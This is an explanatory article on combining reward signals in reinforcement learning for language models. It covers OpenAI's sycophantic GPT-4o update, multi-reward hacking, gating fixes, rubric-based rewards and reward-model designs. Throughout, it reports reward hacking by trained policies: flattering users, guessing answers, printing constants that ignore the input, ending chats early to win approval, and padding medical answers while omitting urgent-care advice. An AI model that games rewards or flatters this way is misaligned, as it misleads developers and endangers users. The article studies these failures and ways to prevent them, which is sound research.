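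OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part" in the model's sycophancy when combined. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

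Adding a new reward can weaken an old one's influence even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The primary reward alone ranks the honest answer first, but adding the two scores puts the flattering answer ahead, with 1.5 against 1.3. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights or the formula. It also has no results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it doesn't establish how much that signal mattered.

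OpenAI's tests before the release gave mostly good results. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. But these tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, so they partly measured what the training had rewarded. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The New York Times later reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns and that OpenAI overruled the team, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

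### A hard reward and an easy one

Li, Woo and colleagues studied summed rewards under controlled conditions in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026). They combined a primary reward, such as one for a correct answer, with an auxiliary reward, such as one for a short answer. They define multi-reward hacking as a case where the policy that maximizes the combined reward is worse, by the developer's true standard, than some other policy. This can happen even if both rewards are accurate, as with Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot.

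In their mathematical model, a policy chooses between an easy behaviour, which always earns the auxiliary reward, and an intended behaviour, which aims for the primary one. (A third option earns nothing, and training soon abandons it.) Two numbers determine the outcome:

- Compatibility, η, is the probability that a response earns both rewards. It is the same for both behaviours.
- The primary success rate, ρ, is the probability that the intended behaviour earns the primary reward in the remaining cases.

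With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the possible results are:

| Result | Sum of rewards | Easy behaviour | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| Primary reward only | 1 | 0% | 81% |
| Auxiliary reward only | 1 | 90% | 0% |
| Neither | 0 | 0% | 9% |
| Average sum | | 1.10 | 1.01 |

The intended behaviour earns the primary reward 91% of the time and the easy behaviour 10%. The easy behaviour still has the higher average reward, because it always earns some reward. The difference between the averages is (1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1.

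Li and colleagues prove that training then converges on the easy behaviour, regardless of the initial policy. The theorem covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives a higher reward for one success than for none. It applies to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. They prove the result for the average update, ignoring the randomness of sampling.

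An easy behaviour can displace the intended one late in training. In one simulation, the policy began with a 45% chance of the intended behaviour and a 5% chance of the easy one. The intended behaviour became more common at first, so a developer who checked only the early results would have seen steady improvement. But after about 10,000 updates, the easy behaviour had reached 99%.

### Why a smaller weight may not help

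If a developer values both rewards equally, the easy behaviour is the right choice in this example. If correctness deserves a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, training on that weighted sum would give the intended behaviour an average reward of 0.83 and the easy one 0.19.

More generally, the intended behaviour has the higher average reward when the auxiliary weight is less than ρ times the primary weight. But ρ varies from prompt to prompt. If ρ is 0.05 for a problem, the auxiliary weight would have to be less than a twentieth of the primary weight.

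GRPO makes this worse because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight wrong answers to a hard problem, and only one is short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the short answer gets a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. Its reward is 0.0875 above the average and the standard deviation is 0.033, so its normalised score is 2.65. With a brevity weight of 0.001, the score is still 2.65, so reducing the weight has no effect when every answer in the group is wrong.

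A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division, so a smaller weight would keep its effect. Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights. A test with a small auxiliary weight would also have been useful.

### Guesses, negative numbers and empty programs

The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, two small language models. The primary reward was always correctness, which a program checked. There were four auxiliary rewards:

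- For mathematics, an answer of fewer than 200 tokens.
- Also for mathematics, a negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have one. This imitates a flaw in an automatic grader.
- For code, a program that runs in under 60 milliseconds.
- Also for code, a program that finishes in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program managed.

The table shows pass@4 for Qwen3-4B, the share of new problems that it solved at least once in four attempts:

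| Training reward | Short answer | Negative answer | Fast program | Instant exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.616 | – | – |
| Each reward normalised, then added | 0.217 | 0.021 | 0.372 | 0.123 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 0.051 | – | – |
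| Lagrangian constraint | 0.222 | 0.040 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues' gate | 0.581 | 0.632 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

When the rewards were summed equally, the policies mostly stopped attempting the problems. With the brevity reward, they wrote a nine-token template containing a guessed number. With the negative-answer reward, they wrote a sentence that only resembled reasoning and gave a negative number. In the published code examples, the programs printed a constant without reading the input.

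Normalising each reward separately did not help, because both rewards already ranged from 0 to 1. A weight of 0.1 on the auxiliary reward prevented the collapse for negative answers with Qwen3-4B, but not with Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 0.040.

Taking the lower of the two rewards gives no credit for a short, wrong answer. However, it also gives none for a long, correct one, so a short guess that is sometimes right can be the easiest way to earn any reward. When both rewards are 0 or 1, this rule is the same as multiplying them, as OpenAI did with helpfulness and safety for GPT-5. But OpenAI's scores were graded rather than binary, and a good refusal could score well on both.

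The Lagrangian result is weak evidence about Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness and limits harm, whereas this version required half of the responses to earn the auxiliary reward and set no minimum for correctness. Once more than half of the responses were short, the auxiliary weight fell to zero within about 20 steps, and the policy then trained on correctness alone. It still ended up writing nine-token guesses, probably because it no longer produced the longer solutions that training could have reinforced. A fairer test would reward brevity subject to a minimum accuracy.

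### How far the test conditions matter

Some settings made a collapse more likely. The mathematics runs with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters limited responses to 512 tokens. Qwen3-4B's responses averaged 497 tokens before training, so many must have been cut short. This made correct answers rarer and explains why even the collapsed policy beat the untrained model on the brevity task.

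Most of the runs also had no KL penalty. The equal sum still collapsed with a weak penalty (β = 0.01), and the policy hardly learned with a penalty 100 times as strong. Li and colleagues did not test any strengths in between.

The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B could use up to 4,096 tokens per response and received the brevity reward for using fewer than 512. When trained on the equal sum, it solved 57.9% of problems, compared with 70.8% when trained on correctness alone and 66.3% with the gate. The negative-answer reward still greatly reduced accuracy, which stayed near the correctness-only level for most of training and then fell to 4.4%.

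In *GDPO*, NVIDIA researchers Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also found a milder effect when the length limit left enough room to reason. They added a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens to a reward for correct mathematics. Their policies learned to meet the limit within about 100 training steps, while accuracy dipped and then recovered. Training on the sum slightly improved DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on four of five tests, but lowered it from 55.4% to 50.2% on AIME, a difficult competition. The severe collapses therefore seem to require a shortcut that earns the auxiliary reward while skipping nearly all of the work.

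### Paying the auxiliary reward only for correct answers

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, pays for the auxiliary reward only when the response also earns the primary one:

r = P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

P and A are the primary and auxiliary rewards, each 0 or 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, an incorrect answer of any length gets 0, a long correct answer gets 0.5, and a short correct answer gets 1. In the earlier example, the easy behaviour now averages 0.10 and the intended behaviour averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505.

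A second theorem shows that, for any positive λ, training now converges on the intended behaviour from any starting point, provided that ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. The intended behaviour must therefore succeed at least sometimes where the easy one fails.

With the gate and the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.581, against 0.220 for the equal sum and 0.634 for correctness alone. Compared with correctness alone, pass@4 was about 5 points lower and answers were 44% shorter, averaging 175 tokens instead of 310. For code, the gate kept accuracy level while the average running time fell from 486 to 434 milliseconds, though that test had only 185 problems.

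Even with the gate, the policy also wrote short answers that were wrong. With Qwen3-1.7B, 39% of responses were short and wrong, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. These responses earned nothing, but the policy had evidently learned to write briefly in general, even on problems it couldn't solve. Single-attempt accuracy fell from 31.0% to 28.2%. The size of the bonus mattered little, since accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4.

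The advantage also depends on the model. With the gate and a brevity reward, Llama-3.1-8B got 62.7% of problems right, compared with 76.6% when trained on correctness alone. The Lagrangian version kept accuracy above 60%. With the negative-answer reward, the gate reached 78.5%, compared with 6.1% for the equal sum.

The idea of conditioning an easy reward on a harder one predates Li and colleagues. Liu and colleagues had already given their length reward only to correct answers, and they credit earlier work for the approach. Their version raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, and to 57.7% when they also normalised the rewards separately. It also produced more long answers. Without separate normalisation, the share over the length limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Li and colleagues add the proof, the comparison with other rules, and a procedure for choosing the primary reward.

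### Choosing the primary reward

The procedure trains a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps. It then measures each copy's per-token KL divergence from the original on text that the copy generates. It selects the reward that causes the least divergence as the primary one and discards the copies.

The reasoning is that a shortcut usually involves behaviour the original model almost never showed, such as answering a mathematics problem with a bare number. With Qwen3-4B, the divergence was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. The procedure selected correctness in all eight combinations of model and auxiliary reward for which Li and colleagues report measurements.

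However, a reward isn't necessarily important just because it moves the policy little. If one reward checks that the answer is in English and the model already always writes in English, all responses get the same score, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, and the policy doesn't move. The procedure would choose this reward as the primary one, and any answer in English would then pass the gate, right or wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. In most projects, the developer knows which goal comes first and can name it directly.

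The primary reward isn't always harder to earn than the auxiliary one. A tool-use experiment in *SAW* (2026) gave correctness and format equal weight, and the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing. The risk described in the theorem doesn't apply when the policy can earn the primary reward as reliably as the auxiliary one.

### Learned scores instead of automatic checks

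Whether the scores come from a test program or a reward model, a policy can raise their sum by giving up points on a difficult attribute to gain more on an easy one. The theorem doesn't apply directly to attribute scores, because they are graded and a response rarely earns all of one and none of another. Learned scores may also have different scales. In *Two is better than one* (2026), one of two rewards had about ten times the other's influence on each token until the researchers normalised them.

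The best evidence on learned scores comes from Meta, whose experiment resembles the GPT-4o update but changes only one reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a response with a heart, called a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety throughout, and only the weight on Love reactions varied:

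| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy with the highest weight learned to end conversations early, and sometimes said goodbye in every turn. It also became more cheerful. As at OpenAI, measured user approval rose while the model got worse in other ways.

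The damage was much smaller than in the mathematics experiments, probably partly because Han and colleagues used a KL penalty and trained each reward on its own set of prompts. A friendly goodbye also can't replace a whole answer as completely as a guessed number can replace a solution. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding Love reactions only when the helpfulness score is high, but they did not test this.

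When the harder reward is a graded score, a developer building such a gate has to decide how high a score counts as earning it. Liu and colleagues give the easier reward only if the harder one reaches a chosen threshold. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, describes a smoother version. It multiplies the auxiliary rewards by F₁ × sigmoid(F₁), where F₁ measures how closely an answer matches a reference, from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 0 when F₁ is 0, 0.31 when it is 0.5 and 0.73 when it is 1. This method worked for a search agent after a plain sum had failed, but the primary reward still relied on a reference answer.

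A learned primary score is easier to exploit than a check against a reference answer. If a helpfulness model scores flattery highly, flattering responses will pass a gate based on helpfulness and also earn the reward for user approval. Llama 2's threshold rule was an earlier gate of this kind, and it let many unsafe responses through because it relied on a learned safety score.

Gating probably helps most with attributes that a policy can raise without improving the content, such as HelpSteer's complexity. It would help less with a pair like helpfulness and correctness, whose ratings nearly always rise and fall together.

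A chat assistant may also have more than one primary goal. For example, an answer to a medical question needs to be both correct and safe. Li and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Rewarding an answer only when both scores pass a threshold would have the same weakness as using the lower of the two rewards, because a policy that rarely meets both conditions would get little guidance on how to improve either score.

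## Rubrics: criteria written for each prompt

NVIDIA's annotators rated every HelpSteer response on the same five attributes, whatever the prompt. A rubric replaces these fixed attributes with a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A language model then judges whether a response meets each criterion.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) includes a medical prompt from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric for this prompt has 32 weighted criteria, including listing urgent warning signs (weight 10), not presenting a single diagnosis as certain (9), and describing whiplash or muscle strain as common injuries (7). A general correctness score would not show which of these an answer had missed.

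The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the judge marks the response as meeting it and 0 otherwise. With positive weights, dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so prompts with long and short rubrics are on the same scale. Unlike a fixed sum of attribute heads, this sum doesn't reduce to a single linear head, because the criteria change with the prompt and the judge takes them as text input.

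### The first results

In July 2025, two groups published methods for training on such criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, with a reference answer as a guide. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

The baseline was a judge that gave each response a single score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method improved on it by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In that method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, which worked better than the weighted sum. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

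A smaller experiment helps explain the gain. Policies trained on the plain score reached 23.9% on HealthBench. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, a rubric written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%, and a rubric based on a reference answer raised it to 35.9%. The rubric and the reference answer each added about 8 points alone, and together they added 12.

None of those baselines was a trained reward model, but Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists with trained reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write checklists for 130,000 user instructions and score responses on each item, then used weighted averages of the scores to choose training pairs for DPO. Training on these pairs improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. Pairs chosen by ArmoRM or by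 a scalar Skywork model improved some results and worsened others.

The advantage of checklists varied by benchmark. On InFoBench, a test of instruction following, the policy scored 78.1 before training, and after training it scored 84.1 with checklists, 83.5 with ArmoRM and 82.0 with Skywork. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered the score to 76.1, which is good evidence that the checklist itself helped. On AlpacaEval, a test of general assistance, Skywork did much better than checklists.

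Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical solution even when the final answer is right.

Viswanathan and colleagues saw signs of reward hacking in their first experiments. The policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, so they gave every checklist an extra criterion that required a direct answer without unnecessary material.

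### Making up for a missed criterion

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. The critical criterion, explaining clearly when the baby needs urgent care, has a weight of 5. Five easy criteria, such as mentioning fluids and recommending a thermometer, have a weight of 2 each, so the total weight is 15.

A response that meets only the easy criteria scores 10/15, or 0.67. A response that meets the critical criterion and two easy ones scores 9/15, or 0.60. Training therefore favours the first response, which never explains when to seek urgent care. This is called compensation, because points for easy criteria make up for missing the critical one.

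Raising the critical weight above 6 would reverse this ranking. But as with Li and colleagues' summed rewards, changing the weights doesn't help when none of the responses GRPO compares earns the harder reward. The policy may then still learn to meet only the easy criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it.

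### When the judge is wrong

A policy can earn undeserved reward because the judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied the two problems separately.

In one study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical and science prompts with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the same responses against the same criteria. In an initial test, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger judge agreed with it on 92% of the criteria in each field.

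Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. The table shows the weighted share that all three panel members rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

These figures cover only newly credited criteria, so they don't mean that most of the reward was undeserved. The share can also rise because real improvements become rarer as training continues. But the weak judge did eventually do harm. With it, the medical policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score ended at 0.316.

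The judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited a point that the response had left unstated or unsupported. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

A stronger judge costs more to run, and checking every response with a panel costs even more. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They gave the policy the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. This gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

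### When the rubric is incomplete

Better judging can't fix a rubric that leaves out part of what makes an answer good. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against the original model on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. Of the 432 prompts that had a clear winner both times, the panel's majority preferred the trained policy on 373 (86%) with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 355 (82%) without it.

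On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers scored higher than the original model's on completeness (5.6 against 4.6), but lower on factual correctness (4.0 against 4.9) and much lower on conciseness (2.8 against 5.7). Their overall rating was also lower (3.9 against 4.9). The average answer had nearly tripled in length.

The likely cause is that 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead someone. Training raised the share of "include" criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

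The 82% figure may overstate the damage. When judging without a rubric, the panel had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. The overall rating on HealthBench prompts also fell by only 0.24 points.

### Hiding criteria at random

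In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to stop policies from relying on the same criteria throughout training. At each step, their method removes a random share of a prompt's criteria and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all 16 responses to the prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, provided a gold score on separate test prompts. The table shows the gold scores for the 8B policies. "Late average" means the average over steps 400 to 600:

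| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the peak gold score but slowed the decline that followed. In science, the gold score fell by 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and by 16.4 with half the criteria removed. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing to train with dropout. But finding the peak requires a more trusted measure than the training reward, whereas dropout needs no extra calls to a judge.

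Removing criteria at random doesn't prevent compensation. In the fever example, the response that meets only the easy criteria leads by 1 point before the scores are divided by the total weight. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, that response still leads by 0.5 points on average. Yang and colleagues show more generally that, before GRPO's normalisation, random removal shrinks the average score differences between responses without changing their order.

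Dropout adds more noise to a response's lead when that lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Suppose one response leads by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. With half the criteria removed, the variance of the lead is 0.25 × 6² = 9 for the first response and 0.25 × 6 × 1² = 1.5 for the second. This should make a shortcut that satisfies one criterion harder to learn. But the same noise affects a critical criterion with a large weight, which a developer would want the policy to learn reliably. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition for why dropout works, not as a proven explanation.

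Random removal also works poorly when several criteria repeat the same requirement. In one rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a childhood injury, three criteria concern how rare it becomes in older children. Removing each with 50% probability eliminates all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, which eliminates the requirement half the time. In the main comparisons, it raised the late average by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

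Nearly all these results come from single training runs. Ordinary dropout was run twice only for a 4B model trained on medical prompts, and the two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 late in training. That 3.1-point difference is larger than dropout's benefit for the 8B medical policy, so the 7-point gain in science is more convincing than the smaller gains. Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score to 27.7, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

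### Requiring criteria to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses compensation with a method called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description. A response receives a group's full weight if it meets all the group's requirements, and nothing otherwise.

In the fever example, suppose one group contains the critical criterion and two easy ones, for a total weight of 9, and another contains the other three easy ones, for a total weight of 6. The response that meets only the easy criteria now scores 6/15, below the 9/15 for the response that meets everything in the first group.

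Each description also ends with a failure clause, which states what makes the response fail the whole group, such as presenting an emergency as non-urgent. The clause lets the rubric penalise mistakes that the original criteria didn't mention.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured two things on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each prompt's own detailed criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both:

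| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
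| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

The weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the resulting policy wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric policy wrote 5,277 and met both. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, since halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness.

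ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost. Strict grouping doesn't seem essential, because partial credit did about as well. Gunjal and colleagues' much simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score, also did about as well. In science, however, the single score recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with ProRubric's 7.5.

A high score in one group can still offset a low score in another. ProRubric divides the car accident rubric into groups with weights of 59 for recognising the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for medical tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that fails to direct the user to urgent care but satisfies the other three groups scores 174/233, or 0.75. An answer that only recognises the emergency scores 0.25. A threshold like Llama 2's, which can override the rest of the reward, would suit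 this case better.

Grouping also relies on the judge to check several requirements at once. Mahmoud and colleagues found that crediting partly met criteria was the most common mistake, so a weak judge might give a group full credit when one part is missing. Judging the criteria individually and having a program combine the verdicts would reduce this risk.

The weighted sum's effect on appropriateness varied by judge and by subject. Appropriateness fell by 8.2 points when scored by Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, and by 28.1 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a separate measure of appropriateness, the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing.

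### Do more criteria make a reward harder to exploit?

A policy trained on about 30 medical criteria could earn reward by meeting the easy ones while missing the critical one. For weighted sums, these studies are evidence against Zhang and colleagues' argument that several scores force a policy to balance them. Combining the same criteria into a few groups, or one overall score, reduced the problem. Detailed criteria may therefore be more useful as instructions for the judge than as separate sources of reward.

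Adding a criterion can still help if it covers something the rubric missed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one to every medical rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. With the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as grouping the original criteria did. With ProRubric, it raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. Incomplete rubrics and compensation therefore both seem to matter, although the new criterion closely resembled what the physicians' criteria tested.

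Even the best of these policies scored below the untrained model's 54.1. Fine-tuning the same model on example answers reached 66.3, with about the same HealthBench coverage as ProRubric. Each example was the best of six candidates according to a rubric, so using rubrics to select training data did not cause the collapse that reinforcement learning did. The example answers may have been better than those the 4B model could write itself. Fine-tuning on them lowered the model's accuracy on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, by 5.7 points.

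## One shared model or several separate ones

In rubric-based training, one language model usually judges every criterion. Developers who score fixed attributes have three main layouts to choose from:

- Heads on a frozen backbone, as in ArmoRM. Training changes only the heads.
- Heads trained together with the backbone, as in SMORM. Every attribute's labels change the features that all the heads use.
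- A separate model for each attribute, as in Llama 2 and Safe RLHF. The models share no parameters after training begins.

### What each layout costs

A linear head on a feature vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights, so five heads add 20,480. For a backbone with 8 billion parameters, that is an increase of about 0.0003%. Five separate models of the same size have 40 billion parameters in total:

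| Layout | Parameters to train | Parameters to store | Backbone passes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads, frozen backbone | 20,480 | 8 billion | 1 |
| Five heads, trained backbone | 8 billion | 8 billion | 1 |
| Five separate models | 40 billion | 40 billion | 5 |

At two bytes per parameter, the shared model takes up 16 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB for the separate models. The number of passes matters most during reinforcement learning, when the policy generates many responses. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy for two epochs on 20,000 prompts, with 32 responses to each prompt. Scoring the resulting 1.28 million responses would take 6.4 million passes with five separate models.

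Separate models can differ in size, so a developer can save money by using a small one for an easy attribute. Developers can also save memory with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Five sets of these matrices sharing one backbone take up much less memory than five full models, but the backbone still has to process each response once per set.

### How attributes help or hinder each other

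When the backbone is trainable, it learns from every attribute's labels, while each head learns only from its own attribute's labels. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes this for a policy with several output heads, and the same holds for a reward model. Each update moves the backbone's parameters in the direction opposite to the sum of the attributes' gradients, where each gradient is the direction in which that attribute's loss rises fastest.

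Suppose the backbone has two parameters, and the gradients are (3, 1) for correctness and (2, 1) for completeness. Their sum is (5, 2). For a small step, the fall in each loss is proportional to the product of its own gradient with the sum:

correctness: 3×5 + 1×2 = 17, compared with 3×3 + 1×1 = 10 when trained alone

completeness: 2×5 + 1×2 = 12, compared with 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 when trained alone

A shared model learns two attributes faster than separate models would. The benefit is largest when one attribute has few labels. For example, fitting a head's 4,096 weights to 2,000 ratings is much easier if the backbone has already learned a useful feature from training on other attributes.

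If the second attribute is instead brevity, with a gradient of (−2, 1), the sum is (1, 2), and the falls in loss are 5 for correctness and 0 for brevity. Correctness improves half as fast as it would alone, and brevity doesn't improve at all. Separate models avoid this conflict, as do heads on a frozen backbone.

An attribute with far more labels than the others can also dominate the training of a shared backbone. ArmoRM's datasets range from 2,400 to 240,000 rated examples, so training a backbone on them in those proportions would use 100 times as many examples from the largest as from the smallest. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment* suggests drawing similar numbers of examples for each objective or adjusting the weights on the objectives' losses.

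A different weakness of a frozen backbone is that its features may already merge two attributes. If the backbone gives a true answer and a plausible false one the same feature vector, every head must score them equally, however good the labels are. This is a particular concern when the backbone comes from a scalar reward model, because its training gave no incentive to separate the attributes unless predicting preferences required it.

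All the heads also inherit the backbone's mistakes, which can limit how much averaging their scores reduces error. Suppose a developer averages five scores, each with an error variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the average has an error variance of 0.2. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the variance is (1 + 4 × 0.9)/5 = 0.92.

Heads that share a backbone can be similar to one another. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses many heads to score the steps of a model's reasoning and adds a random network to each head to make them differ. If these networks have too little weight, the heads lack diversity. Going from 10 heads to 100 raised the average benchmark score only from 56.05 to 56.57. These heads all estimate the same quantity, so heads for different attributes may be less alike. Separate models aren't fully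 independent either if they start from the same language model or learn from the same annotators.

### Pragma-VL: parallel, sequential and single heads

Wen and colleagues compared three arrangements of heads on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. GPT-4o had rated responses from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and had chosen weights for the two according to the query. The reward models were:

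- Single: one head predicts the weighted score.
- Sequential: the backbone and two heads learn to predict helpfulness and harmlessness. Training then freezes them and fits a small network that turns the two scores into the weighted score.
- Parallel: three heads predict helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted score, and train together with the backbone.

The table shows how often each model ranked a pair correctly when the labeled scores differed by at least 2:

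| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | – | – | 79.1% |
| Sequential | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Parallel | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

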